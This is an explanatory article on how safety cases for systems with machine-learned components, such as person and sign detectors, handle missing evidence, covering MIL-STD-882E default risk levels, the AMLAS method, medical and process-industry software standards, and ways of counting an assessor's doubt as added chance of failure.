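# How safety cases for learned systems treat missing evidence as added risk

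## Safety cases, learned components and the gaps in their evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Many industries that run hazardous systems, including nuclear power, rail, defence and air traffic control, rely on safety cases to decide whether a system may enter service. The UK Ministry of Defence uses much the same definition in its online safety guidance, ASEMS. Its *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) allows the evidence to include history, analysis, tests and judgement.

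Developers now write safety cases for systems with learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from programmers' instructions. These components rarely come with all the evidence a safety case needs, so assessors have to decide how much riskier, if at all, the missing evidence makes the system.

### Hazard, severity and risk

The US Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (2012), usually called MIL-STD-882E, defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to a mishap. A mishap is an event that unintentionally causes death, injury, illness, or damage to property or the environment. For example, oil on a factory floor is a hazard, and the fall it causes is a mishap. Risk combines a mishap's severity, meaning the size of its possible consequences, with its probability. The department has since amended the standard, and GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *MIL-STD-882E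 Change 1* (2023) dates the current edition to September 2023.

An assessor rates a risk by looking up its severity and probability in a table. Severity has four categories, from Negligible to Catastrophic, which covers any mishap that could kill. Probability runs from Frequent down to Improbable, with one further level for hazards that designers have removed. Each pairing gives a risk level of High, Serious, Medium or Low. A possible death is a High risk if the assessor judges its probability Occasional, a Serious risk if Remote, and a Medium risk if Improbable, which generally means less than one in a million. The risk level also determines who must take responsibility. As Rodriguez explained in *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), a conference talk on the standard's definitions, a program manager may accept a Medium risk, but a High risk must go to the acquisition executive.

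### From claim to evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety case as a chain of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property, for example that a car's camera system recognises stop signs in time for the car to halt. Evidence is an artifact, such as a test report or a hazard log, that establishes facts. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim.

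A safety case needs an argument to connect its evidence to its claims. If a test report shows that the camera system found 990 of 1,000 stop signs, that result supports the claim only if the signs and weather in the test resembled those on the car's routes, and only if the car runs the same version of the software. Each condition is a smaller claim that needs its own support. Whoever writes the safety case keeps dividing claims in this way until each one rests on an artifact. An evidence gap is any point where a claim lacks the artifact, data or reasoning it needs.

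### The artifacts a learned component should have

An assessor needs a list of the expected evidence to know what is missing. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) provides one in a method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). The method has six stages that run alongside development, and each ends with a piece of the safety argument and the artifacts that support it. The paper's worked example is a road sign detector. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies a specification for AI safety in road vehicles to the same detector.

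| Stage | Main artifacts | Example for the sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Descriptions of the system, its environment and the component; safety requirements for the component | A requirement to detect a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames |
| Requirements | The same requirements in a form that suits machine learning; results of checking them | A minimum score of 0.90 for mean average precision, which combines finding signs, avoiding false alarms and placing signs correctly |
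| Data | Data requirements and their justification; separate data for development, internal tests and verification; a log of how the team produced them | Validation results that show too few images with heavy rain |
| Learning | The trained model; a development log; internal test results | A log entry that justifies starting from a network built for an autonomous truck |
| Verification | Results on data that played no part in development; a justification of those data | A plot showing that the score stays above 0.90 up to a stated level of haze |
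| Deployment | A log of deployment assumptions; integration test plan and results | A note that the car's computer needs a lighter software library, which may reduce accuracy |

The stages feed back into one another. If the detector fails in haze during verification, the team may have to rewrite a requirement, collect more images and train again.

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied the whole AMLAS process to SMIRK, a system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. The edition they followed prescribes 34 artifacts, and they produced all of them. The safety case was large even though they deliberately chose easy conditions: a country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Yet the full set of artifacts left gaps in the evidence. The team trained the detector on three simulated human figures and verified it on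 three others, from a simulator catalogue that contained no girls and no female road workers. Borg and colleagues insist that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

AMLAS mainly suits components that learn from labelled examples before release, and Paterson and colleagues did not design it for large language models. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to components that learn by trial and reward. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) lists it among the recent methods for assuring autonomous systems.

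### Why gaps remain

Conventional software has a specification, and a reviewer can trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it. No one engineers a trained model line by line, as Lee and colleagues point out, and developers discover much of what it can do only after training. The US National Academies say in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) that the training data are in effect the specification, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Safety then depends on smoothness, the assumption that an input between two training examples will get a response between theirs. Some learning algorithms have trouble meeting that condition.

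Conditions of use can also differ from conditions of testing. A model trained on patients at a university hospital may do worse at a hospital that treats mostly veterans or rural patients. Learning methods favour common cases, so errors rise when rare cases become more frequent. Models can also rely on accidental cues. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. Tests would not reveal this if the test pictures had the same snow.

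After developers retrain a model, the existing test results describe a version that is no longer in the vehicle. Paterson and colleagues therefore repeat their deployment stage at each update. Freezing the model would keep the results valid, but a system that works among people and traffic will meet new kinds of object, and the National Academies consider continual retraining a requirement for such systems. Lee and colleagues note that a company that builds on another firm's model may find that the model has changed without notice.

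### Four kinds of gap

Sometimes evidence is missing because the team never did a hazard analysis, tested in fog, or recorded where its images came from. The usual notation for drawing safety cases has a symbol for a claim that does not yet have support. US military practice goes further and assigns software a level of rigor, the set of analysis and test tasks it must undergo, so that an assessor can see which tasks remain.

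In other cases the team did the work but got too little data, as with the sign detector's shortage of heavy-rain images. When the required failure rate is low, there can be too little data even if the component passes every test. A component that fails on average once in 200 uses has a better than one-in-three chance of passing all of 200 independent tests.

A large dataset can still come from the wrong conditions. The sign detector was meant for British roads, but its roughly 52,000 images came from Germany and from a different camera. According to Hawkins, the developers removed the signs that do not apply in the UK and argued that the two cameras performed comparably. They had too few images of heavy rain, so they added synthetic ones from a generative model. This creates a new gap in the evidence, because an assessor must now ask whether artificial rain affects the detector as real rain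 does. The developers sensibly inspected random samples of the synthetic images, but an image that looks real to a person may still differ from a photograph in ways that affect a neural network.

An unexamined assumption is the hardest gap to notice, because the paperwork can look complete. Every AMLAS argument assumes that the engineers of the wider system have identified the right safety requirements for the component. Paterson and colleagues report that, during the deployment of a tool that helps diagnose prostate cancer, hazards emerged that the design-stage analysis had not listed. In one, the tool classified a sample correctly but marked too little of the tissue on its map. More tests of classification accuracy would probably not have revealed this hazard. Somebody had to think of a specific reason why the safety claim might fail, which safety engineers call a defeater.

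### Measured rates, judgements and what nobody knows

Quantitative evidence consists of measured frequencies of failure. Qualitative evidence consists of reviews, analyses and expert judgement expressed in words or categories, such as rating a collision as Remote. The Department of Defense generally prefers numbers if they are representative, and uses the verbal levels when it has none. Representative numbers are hard to get for learned components. Verification data in AMLAS deliberately include a disproportionate number of difficult cases, so the failure rate on those data is not the rate to expect in service, which depends on how often each kind of situation occurs in use (the operational profile).

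Even a good estimate of a component's failure rate leaves two kinds of uncertainty. The first is chance variation. If assessors knew that the rate was exactly 1 in 1,000 uses, they still could not say whether the component would fail tomorrow, and further study of the rate would not change that. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Assessors usually do not know the rate. It might be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 50, and more evidence could help settle which. Gaps in evidence create this second kind of uncertainty. Discovering that a detector's fog tests are missing does not change how well it works in fog, so it is not obvious that the discovery should change its risk rating.

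Engineers often express the failure rate of functions that protect people as a probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that a component fails when it next has to act. The international standard IEC 61508 groups these probabilities into bands called safety integrity levels (SILs). In a table by the industrial supplier Pepperl+Fuchs, SIL 1 covers a pfd between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, and SIL 2 a pfd between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. These bands apply to functions that have to act no more than once a year. For functions that have to act more often, the standard uses the number of dangerous failures per hour.

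A probability of failure on demand (pfd) differs from the error rate that machine learning engineers usually report. Borg and colleagues allowed their detector to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, measured image by image. A moving vehicle takes many images of the same person. If misses were independent, a detector with a 7% miss rate would miss someone in three successive images only about once in 2,900 times. But misses tend to have causes that persist. Whatever hides a person in one image will probably still hide them a tenth of a second later, so this calculation probably underestimates how often the detector misses someone repeatedly.

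### The factory vehicle

Consider a driverless vehicle that carries parts around a factory. Its camera feeds a learned person detector, and when the detector finds someone in the vehicle's path, the vehicle stops. Each occasion on which a person is in the path counts as one demand. The required pfd is 1 in 1,000, at the strict edge of SIL 2. (People will cross the vehicle's path far more than once a year, so IEC 61508 would call for an hourly rate, but a rate per encounter is easier to reason about.)

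The detector did well in daytime tests. Nobody has tested it in steam or low light, although both occur in the factory. The record of its training data is also incomplete.

Nobody has run the night-shift tests, and an assessor who lets the daytime results stand in for them is relying on data from the wrong conditions. The National Academies name low light and smoke among the conditions in which a camera image becomes ambiguous. The training record is also incomplete, so nobody can check whether the images included people who crouch, carry loads or wear the factory's overalls. The claim that training covered the people on site therefore rests on an unexamined assumption. Even in daylight there may be too few tests to support a figure as low as 1 in 1,000. Borg and colleagues judged a missed pedestrian highly controllable because the driver could still brake, but here there is no one on board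 to do so.

A collision could kill, so its severity is Catastrophic, and the risk rating depends on its probability. Suppose the daytime results alone would persuade an assessor to rate that probability as Remote, which makes the risk Serious. The assessor might keep that rating because no test has found a problem. Another might raise the probability to Occasional, and the risk to High, because no one has tested the conditions where failure is most likely. A third might refuse to express the missing tests as a probability and list them beside the rating as unfinished work. All three have the same evidence but disagree about how gaps in it should affect the risk rating.

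## Assigning a default risk level to unfinished safety work

An assessor following MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense standard, would record the factory vehicle's software as a High risk because required safety work on it is unfinished. The standard sets this level in advance, based on how much harm the software could do and how much control it has over the equipment, so the assessor would not have to estimate how often the detector fails.

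The best argument for a rule like this is that it gives developers a reason to look for evidence they would otherwise have a reason to avoid. Developers are also usually the people best placed to get that evidence. Suppose the tests in steam are the only work left, and the developers think there is a 30% chance that the results will be bad enough to raise the rating from Serious to High. If missing tests don't affect the rating, the developers can guarantee a Serious rating by skipping them. If missing tests mean a High rating, skipping them guarantees High, while running them gives a 70% chance of Serious.

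A fixed default also avoids an argument that can't be resolved. No one knows how well the detector works in steam, so any probability an assessor wrote down would be a guess. With the default in place, the program instead has to decide whether to pay for the work or find an official who will accept the risk without it.

### Why software has its own method

An assessor who lacks representative failure data can still describe the probability of most hazards in words. "Remote," for example, means that a mishap is unlikely but possible in the life of one item, and that it can reasonably be expected to happen across a whole fleet.

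The Department of Defense uses a different method for software because it considers the failure probability of a single software function difficult at best to determine, and rules out basing it on historical data. Most software is written for one application, so it has no failure record comparable to the one a manufacturer can compile from thousands of identical pumps.

This reasoning fits learned components less well than ordinary code, because developers routinely measure a detector's error rate on thousands of images. But those images may not resemble conditions in the factory. An assessor who distrusts the measured rate is in much the same position as one who has no rate, and both can use the standard's alternative.

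### Severity, control and the criticality index

The alternative uses a control category instead of a probability. An assessor rates the severity of the possible mishap in the usual way, then assigns the software to one of five control categories based on what stands between a software error and an accident. Severity and control category together give a software criticality index from 1, the most critical, to 5.

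| Control category | Meaning | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Software controls hazardous equipment, and nothing else can reliably step in to prevent a mishap | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous | Independent safety mechanisms have time to detect the problem and step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault tolerant | Something else must complete each command, and redundant, independent mechanisms cover every defined hazardous condition | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
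| Influential | Software informs an operator, who does not need to act to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | Software neither controls hazardous equipment nor supplies safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines the level of rigor, and also the default risk level if the program does not finish the required tasks.

| Index | Minimum tasks | Default if tasks are unspecified or incomplete |
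|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety tests | HIGH |
| 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety tests | SERIOUS |
| 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety tests | MEDIUM |
| 4 | Safety tests | LOW |
| 5 | None | None |

The Department of Defense specifies that the grid of index numbers is not an assessment of risk, although it looks like a risk table. The tasks are the minimum a program must do to assess what the software contributes to risk. Once the program has done them, it uses the results to make that assessment, and the default no longer applies.

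### What unfinished work does to the rating

The default levels come from the standard's Table VI. When tasks are incomplete, the program documents the software's contribution to system risk at the default level and reports it to the program manager. The manager must then either pay for the tasks to be done or prepare a formal risk assessment so that someone with the right authority can accept the risk, and must document the choice. That person must accept the risk before people, equipment or the environment can be exposed to the hazard.

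The default risk level depends on how critical the software is, not on how much work is missing. For index 1 software, a program records HIGH whether it has done none of the required tasks or all of them except the tests in steam. A program that has done no work on index 4 software records LOW.

This is crude, and it weakens the incentive that justifies the rule. If a program has ten tasks, finishing the ninth does not improve its rating while the tenth remains unfinished. A rule that added the assessor's doubt to the probability of failure could assign less risk to a small gap in the evidence than to a large one, but someone would have to put a number on the doubt.

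JS-SSA's *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide from the US services' joint software safety authorities, leaves more room for judgement when a team finds that it has only partly built a required safety feature. The team should then consider the severity of the mishap, the other safeguards and how they combine, the system's ability to recover from failure, and the evidence from completed tasks. For tests that the team never ran, the guide still refers to Table VI.

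Some defaults are lower than the ordinary ratings for mishaps of the same severity. For a Catastrophic mishap, the defaults of HIGH and SERIOUS match the ordinary ratings for Occasional and Remote probability. But unfinished work on Influential software with Critical consequences counts only as LOW, while the ordinary rating for a Critical mishap is at least Medium as long as the hazard exists. A reader of the hazard log could easily miss that the ordinary rating covers the whole mishap and the default covers the software's contribution to it.

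Programs can also change what counts as unfinished. JS-SSA lets a program tailor its table of specific tasks if both the buyer and the developer approve. For example, a program short of time might review only its safety-critical requirements. JS-SSA acknowledges that budgets and schedules influence these choices and warns that they will probably increase safety risk. It recommends changing which tasks apply at each level rather than rewording the tasks. Table VI offers some protection because it covers tasks that a program never specified as well as tasks it never finished, but this depends on a reviewer noticing that a task is missing from the list.

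### The factory vehicle in the tables

Nothing else will stop the vehicle if the detector misses someone, so the detector is Autonomous. Because a collision would also be Catastrophic, its index is 1. Its tests in steam and low light are missing, so the default risk level is HIGH.

Suppose the factory adds a laser scanner that can trip the brakes by itself. The detector is then classed as Semi-autonomous, but the index for a Catastrophic mishap is still 1, and the default is HIGH even if the scanner prevents 99 collisions in 100. The scanner would count in the ordinary assessment of the collision hazard, where a lower probability can lower the rating.

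To reach an index of 2, the team would have to redesign the vehicle so that the detector can only request movement. A separate safety controller would check the scanner before granting the request, and a pressure-sensitive bumper would cut the motor on contact. The detector would then plausibly count as Redundant fault tolerant. The default would fall to SERIOUS even though the tests were still missing, and the team would no longer have to analyse the code.

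The redesign also needs its own evidence. Steam scatters both the scanner's laser light and the light that reaches the camera, so the scanner and the detector could fail together. The category requires independent mechanisms in every defined hazardous condition, which here includes steam. Radar might complement the camera better than a laser would. If the assessor accepts the design as redundant without checking for independence in steam, the team will have lowered its default risk level by adding a second untested claim.

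The detector could reach an index of 3 only if it were no longer part of the protection. For example, it might report crowded aisles to a supervisor while other equipment prevented collisions. Unfinished work would then count as MEDIUM risk. Signs and staff training would not be enough protection, because the Department of Defense advises programs to avoid relying on them alone when a mishap could be Catastrophic or Critical.

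### Defaults in medicine and the process industries

Other industries also manage software risk without a believable failure probability. IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, is stricter than the Department of Defense's approach. Its 2006 edition required manufacturers to assume a 100% probability of software failure when they classified software by risk. The 2015 amendment kept this assumption but made more allowance for safeguards outside the software.

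Under the amended text, a manufacturer assumes that the software fails and asks whether external safeguards keep the risk acceptable. If they do, or if the software cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, it belongs to Class A. Otherwise, it belongs to Class B if it could contribute only to non-serious injury, and to Class C if it could contribute to serious injury or death. The class determines how much development work the manufacturer must do and document. Until the manufacturer assigns a class, the Class C requirements apply, which are the strictest.

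The assumption of certain failure applies no matter how many tests a manufacturer has done, so it is not a penalty for missing evidence. A manufacturer who leaves out tests still fails to comply with the standard. Under MIL-STD-882E, by contrast, a program that completes its tasks can earn a lower risk rating.

US military engineers do make the same assumption in some fault trees, which are diagrams that show which combinations of failures lead to an accident. When engineers put numbers in a fault tree, JS-SSA advises them to set the probability of software failure to one, which shows how much the design depends on the software. Suppose the vehicle's scanner misses a person once in 100 encounters, the bumper fails to prevent serious injury once in 10, and the two fail independently. If the detector always fails, a serious collision happens once in 1,000 encounters, which just meets the factory's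 requirement. Without the scanner and bumper, every encounter ends in a collision, so the analysis does not support the design.

IEC 61511 is the standard for safety systems in chemical plants and other process industries. Under its 2016 edition, engineers may claim that a plant's ordinary control system, as opposed to a dedicated safety system, reduces risk by a factor of 10 at most, unless they design and manage it to the standard's safety requirements. If a fault in the control system could start an accident, they may not assume a dangerous failure rate lower than one per 100,000 hours, or about one every 11 years.

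Neither standard covers factory vehicles, but the process industry's cap can easily be applied to the example. The detector would be assumed to fail at least once in 10 encounters, however good its daytime results. The estimated rate of serious collisions would then be one in 10,000 encounters with the scanner and bumper, and one in 10 without them, which is a hundred times worse than the requirement. Under the cap, ordinary engineering earns some credit, but larger claims require stronger evidence. This seems a reasonable compromise for a detector that clearly works in daylight, though a factor of 10 may be too much credit in steam, where nobody has tested it.

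NASA's software engineering handbook recommends that projects keep AI out of safety-critical applications unless the appropriate authority has approved a documented AI safety case and risk controls. This default restricts use instead of assigning a number to the risk. A project without an approved safety case and risk controls would not use the AI for that purpose, so it would not reach the stage of accepting a High risk.

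### Code analysis and trained networks

The American default assumes that a program could finish the tasks with enough money. This is doubtful for a neural network with an index of 1, because the tasks include analyzing the code.

Under JS-SSA, reviewers should check whether the logic is accurate and no more complex than necessary, whether the code does anything unintended, and whether each requirement leads to code that fulfils it. A neural network's running code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, layer after layer, and a reviewer can confirm that it does so correctly. But the detector's ability to recognise a crouching person depends on a huge set of learned numbers, and no line of code corresponds to "crouching".

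Automated checks have the same weakness. Modified condition/decision coverage, a common check for critical software, measures whether the tests have shown that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. In ordinary code, a decision might be "if the door is open and the motor is on, cut the power". A network's code contains few decisions like that, so a handful of images might satisfy the measure even if engineers learn almost nothing from them about how the network handles people in steam.

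Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021), in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, concluded that a program would probably be unable to complete the full index 1 tasks for a learned function. They considered exhaustive testing as an alternative, but even small systems have too many possible inputs. For example, an 8-by-8-pixel greyscale image with 256 brightness levels can take about 10^154 different forms.

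The default is supposed to give the program manager a choice between paying for the work and accepting the risk. If no amount of money can complete the work, the manager can only accept the risk, and the detector stays at HIGH however careful its developers are. Nagy and Sivapragasam therefore advise programs to give learned functions less autonomy until better methods of analysis exist. With enough redundancy, the index falls to 2 and the code analysis is no longer required.

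That only partly solves the problem, because index 2 still requires an analysis of the design. Nagy and Sivapragasam list several open questions, including what it means to analyse the architecture, design or code when the developers themselves have a limited understanding of how a network works. An engineer can examine a network's layers and its connections to other equipment, but this may not reveal a dangerous blind spot.

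JS-SSA's existing tasks on timing, corrupted data and faulty inputs still apply to the ordinary code that brings images to the detector and passes its output to the brakes. If that code delivers an old image, or two processes overwrite each other's data, the vehicle may hit someone the network would have recognised.

### Proposals for new tasks

The default risk level also applies only to unfinished tasks on the standard's short list, and the list in MIL-STD-882E does not mention training data. A strict assessor might treat the factory's incomplete training record as part of the design analysis and count that analysis as unfinished, but a lenient one might not.

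Nagy and Sivapragasam looked for tasks that would cover such gaps. They invented a program in which two robots deliver hazardous packages along routes chosen by a learned planner, and they counted delivery to the wrong person as a Catastrophic mishap. They found that the existing method for setting severity, control category and index worked without change, because whether a function is learned doesn't matter at that stage, but they ran into problems when they got to the tasks.

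They propose that a program first ask whether a function was built from approximate data, such as simulations, and whether it was built from a sample that covers only part of what it will meet in use. If either is true, the function gets extra scrutiny. The factory's person detector would get it because its sample was incomplete. The program then has to explain why ordinary software would not do and why the function needs its autonomy. It also has to address how corrupted inputs would affect the function and whether the training data resemble conditions in use.

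*Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems* (Nagy, 2022) includes these questions in an AI Development Plan that a buyer can require by contract. One is whether an independent outsider will review the training, validation and test data. The factory's developers could not answer it well without a complete record. The wider research produced 14 tasks across requirements, architecture, algorithm design, code and testing, and Nagy's slides include nine of them in the plan.

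These tasks are more relevant to a learned component than a line-by-line review, and a team could finish them. But many are open questions that end in "explain" or "why or why not?", with no threshold for a pass. A team could complete such a task by admitting that its data are poor, and the program would then have to judge separately how much that matters, without help from the default. The tasks also come from an invented program, which can show that engineers can do them but not that systems that pass them have fewer accidents.

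The US Army reached a similar conclusion. *Armaments Center Analysis of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Impacts* (Schumeg, 2022) reported that the level of rigor needs to be adapted to how developers build AI, and that the work to be done includes new tasks and a new criticality index. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024), from the Army's aviation and missile safety office, went further and marked several steps of the software safety process for adaptation. The office has begun to update its software safety policy, Regulation 385-17.

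Mutuel also recommends system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe commands as well as broken parts. An analyst asks whether harm could follow if the system fails to give a command, gives it, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or too late. On the factory vehicle, the brake might never engage, engage too late, or engage so hard that the load falls on someone. It might also release too soon because steam has hidden a person who is still in the way. Each of these failures suggests a test, and a count of missed people per image would not cover all of them.

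When the Army applied the method to its future helicopters and their drones, the analysts found missing interfaces and produced new test cases. The method helps identify tasks that nobody has listed because it generates the list from the system's actual use. Mutuel describes it as a possible approach, not a complete solution.

The office expects to handle AI systems up to the point where they make decisions that a human can override. Under the current tables, software that could cause a Catastrophic mishap still has an index of 1, even if the human has time to override it.

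### The successor to MIL-STD-882E

New tasks would carry more weight in a new edition of the standard, which the US military has been working towards for years. Green (2023) reports in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* that the Air Force drafted a revision, MIL-STD-882F, in January 2021. Its cover letter described the existing guidance on AI and machine learning as "woefully lacking". The draft included some safety tasks for contractors, but its criticality table and index for AI were unfinished.

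A month later, defence officials decided to set up a joint working group, which could recommend a revision, a switch to a civilian standard or a mix of the two. By 2023, the last step in plans presented to the NDIA, a defence industry association, was a first draft of 882F for the group to consider. In a conference talk called *MIL-STD-882E* (2024), DeLuca and Vega of the Pentagon's engineering office reported that reviewers had found 62 gaps in the current standard. The Air Force would prepare 882F in stages, but only if the working group recommended it and a higher council approved.

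The September 2023 amendment dealt with harm to civilians, and there is no sign that 882F has been published. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a safety supplement dated 1 May, still refers to risk levels in MIL-STD-882E, and the standards library EverySpec lists E as the latest revision. Programs with learned components therefore still work from a task list written for conventional software, unless their contracts specify something better.

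### Ignorance recorded as danger

Critics can fairly object that the rule confuses ignorance with danger. Missing tests don't make the detector any worse, yet they earn it the same HIGH rating in the hazard log as repeated test failures would. The rating therefore doesn't show whether the detector needs testing or replacing.

The standard's default is partly justified. If a program has not done the required tasks, it has no assessment of what the software contributes to risk, so the standard assigns a default level. This withholds a lower rating until somebody has done the work to justify one, and it does not require anyone to believe that the detector is dangerous. Many ordinary rules work this way. For example, a bank that cannot verify a borrower's income may refuse the loan without believing that the borrower is poor.

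The answer works for deciding whether to release a system, but less well for other uses of the rating. A manager with money for one repair might have to choose between a detector rated HIGH for missing tests and a brake rated SERIOUS because it is known to stick. To put the detector first, the manager needs some reason to think that missing work is associated with failure, and the default rating doesn't provide one. The hazard log should at least distinguish a HIGH assigned for missing work from a HIGH based on evidence about the hazard. JS-SSA already requires programs to document each test criterion they have not met, so the log only has to keep that information with the rating.

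### Acceptance as a routine

A second worry is that officials will come to treat signing as a formality. The rule works only if they are reluctant to accept a High risk, and they may become less reluctant if every learned component with an index of 1 is rated High for the same unavoidable reason.

In their table of stakeholders, Nagy and Sivapragasam describe a program manager who accepts the safety risk while under pressure to meet a military requirement. They describe the soldier who uses the system as assuming it is safe, unaware that the safety work is incomplete.

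The pressure has grown since then. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) describes a January 2026 memorandum from the head of the Department of War, the name the Department of Defense took in late 2025. The memorandum ranks the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of imperfect alignment. It calls for new AI models to reach users within 30 days of their public release, and it creates a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by statute. MIL-STD-882E applies to a program through its contract, so the board could presumably waive the tasks. This pressure does not prove that officials have started to sign without thinking.

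The standard has some protection against this. A representative of the users takes part throughout and must formally agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk, so the program cannot accept these risks alone. The government keeps the documents supporting the decision for the life of the system. If use in service shows that the risk is higher or lower than expected, someone has to accept the revised risk. JS-SSA adds that a program should reconsider an acceptance when it moves to its next contract, which makes it harder for one signature to cover years of updates.

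These measures make a careless signature easier to trace, but they do not help an official tell a careful program from a careless one when both have the same rating. Setting achievable tasks would help with this. If the factory's list required tests in steam and low light and a complete record of the training images, a careful team could finish it, and a HIGH rating would again mean that somebody had left out work they could have done.

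## Counting doubt about a claim as a chance of failure

Putting a number on the remaining doubt makes it possible to distinguish a small gap in the evidence from a large one, which a default risk level does not. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) argued in *Confidence* that every reliability claim needs such a number, and that the risk figure should include the doubt. If a detector may be worse than its developers claim, its chance of failing tomorrow is higher than their claim implies.

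A claim without a level of confidence is hard to interpret because the same evidence supports different claims at different levels of confidence. *Limits to Dependability Assurance* (Littlewood, 2007) gives the example of software that passes 4,602 realistic tests without a failure. An assessor who trusts the tests can be 99% confident that the software's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 1 in 1,000, 90% confident that it is below 1 in 2,000, or 50% confident that it is below about 1 in 6,700. A developer could truthfully quote any of these three bounds.

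### The worst-case bound

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that the factory vehicle's detector has a pfd of 0.001 and a 10% chance that it has a pfd of 0.1. For this assessor, the chance that the detector fails on the next demand is the average of the two pfds, weighted by their probabilities: 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109. The same method works for any number of possible values.

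Few experts can give a probability for every possible value of a system's pfd (probability of failure on demand). Bloomfield and colleagues therefore ask only how much doubt, *x*, the expert has that the pfd is below *y*. Many sets of beliefs are consistent with that answer, and they use the one that makes failure most likely to calculate an upper bound on the probability of failure.

- The expert has confidence 1 − *x* that the pfd is between 0 and *y*. The worst value in that range is *y*, which contributes (1 − *x*)*y* to the chance of failure.
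- The expert has doubt *x*, which covers values from *y* up to 1. The worst value there is 1, meaning that the detector fails every time, which contributes *x*.

The total is (1 − *x*)*y* + *x*, or *x* + *y* − *xy*. Both *x* and *y* are usually small, so the bound is close to *x* + *y*, the doubt plus the claimed probability of failure.

| What the expert believes | Highest chance of failure on the next demand |
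|---|---|
| 95% confident that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 20 |
| 99% confident that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 91 |
| 99% confident that the pfd is below 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 99 |
| 99.91% confident that the pfd is below 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |

The factory needs a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 1,000. An expert who argues for exactly that figure must be certain of it, because any doubt pushes the total chance of failure over the target. The usual solution is to argue for a stronger claim, such as 1 in 10,000, and rely only on the weaker one. The stronger claim uses up 0.0001 of the permitted 0.001, which leaves about 0.0009 for doubt. The expert therefore needs 99.91% confidence in 1 in 10,000.

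Making the claim ten times stronger without reducing the doubt achieves very little, as the two middle rows of the table show. Even a belief that the software may be perfect hardly helps. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, considered an expert with 99% confidence in a pfd below 1 in 2,000, for whom the bound is 0.010495. If the same expert also gives a 90% chance that the software has no faults at all, the bound falls only to 0.010045, because the 1% doubt remains and makes up nearly all of the total.

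### Skewed beliefs about the failure rate

Doubt can raise the risk figure even if nobody assumes the worst. An expert might think a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.003 is most likely. Because a pfd cannot fall below zero, the true value can be at most 0.003 lower than this, but it can be much higher. For example, it would be 0.002 lower if it were a third of the estimate and 0.006 higher if it were three times the estimate. An expert who thinks these two errors are equally likely should expect more failures than a pfd of 0.003 would produce.

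Bloomfield and colleagues modelled such beliefs with a log-normal distribution, which forms a bell curve when plotted against the logarithm of the pfd. Reactor safety studies often use this distribution. If σ is the standard deviation of the pfd's natural logarithm, the mean pfd is e^(1.5σ²) times the most likely value. The mean is the chance of failure on the next demand, so wider uncertainty increases the risk even if the most likely value stays the same.

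They held the most likely value at 0.003, near the middle of SIL 2, and varied the spread. With σ at about 0.44, the mean is 0.004, and the expert is about 99% confident that the system is in SIL 2 or better. With σ at about 0.9, the mean rises to 0.01, where SIL 1 begins. The expert's confidence in SIL 2 or better falls to about 67%, and the system merits only SIL 1, even though the most likely value is still 0.003.

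IEC 61508 specifies 70% confidence for some hardware failure data but sets no explicit confidence level for a SIL as a whole. In this example, 70% confidence would put the mean only just inside SIL 2.

Bloomfield and colleagues got similar results with a different lopsided distribution, and an experiment with twelve experts made a lopsided shape more plausible. But using the log-normal adds a strong assumption about how high the pfd could be. In the wider case, it implies only about a one in a thousand chance that the pfd is above 0.1. If the expert had said only that a pfd below 0.01 was 67% likely, the worst-case bound would have been about 0.34. For the factory's detector, the log-normal figure would be hard to defend if the vehicle often runs in steam, because nobody knows whether the detector can detect people there at all.

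### Discounting a claim by one level

Safety assessors were already crediting a system with SIL 1 when the evidence pointed to SIL 2 but left them uneasy. The skewed-belief calculation gives a reason for this rule of thumb, but suggests that a one-level discount may be too small. Bloomfield and colleagues recommended a heavy discount, such as two levels, when a case rests mainly on expert judgement and on following a prescribed process. They also suggested possibly capping what such a case can claim.

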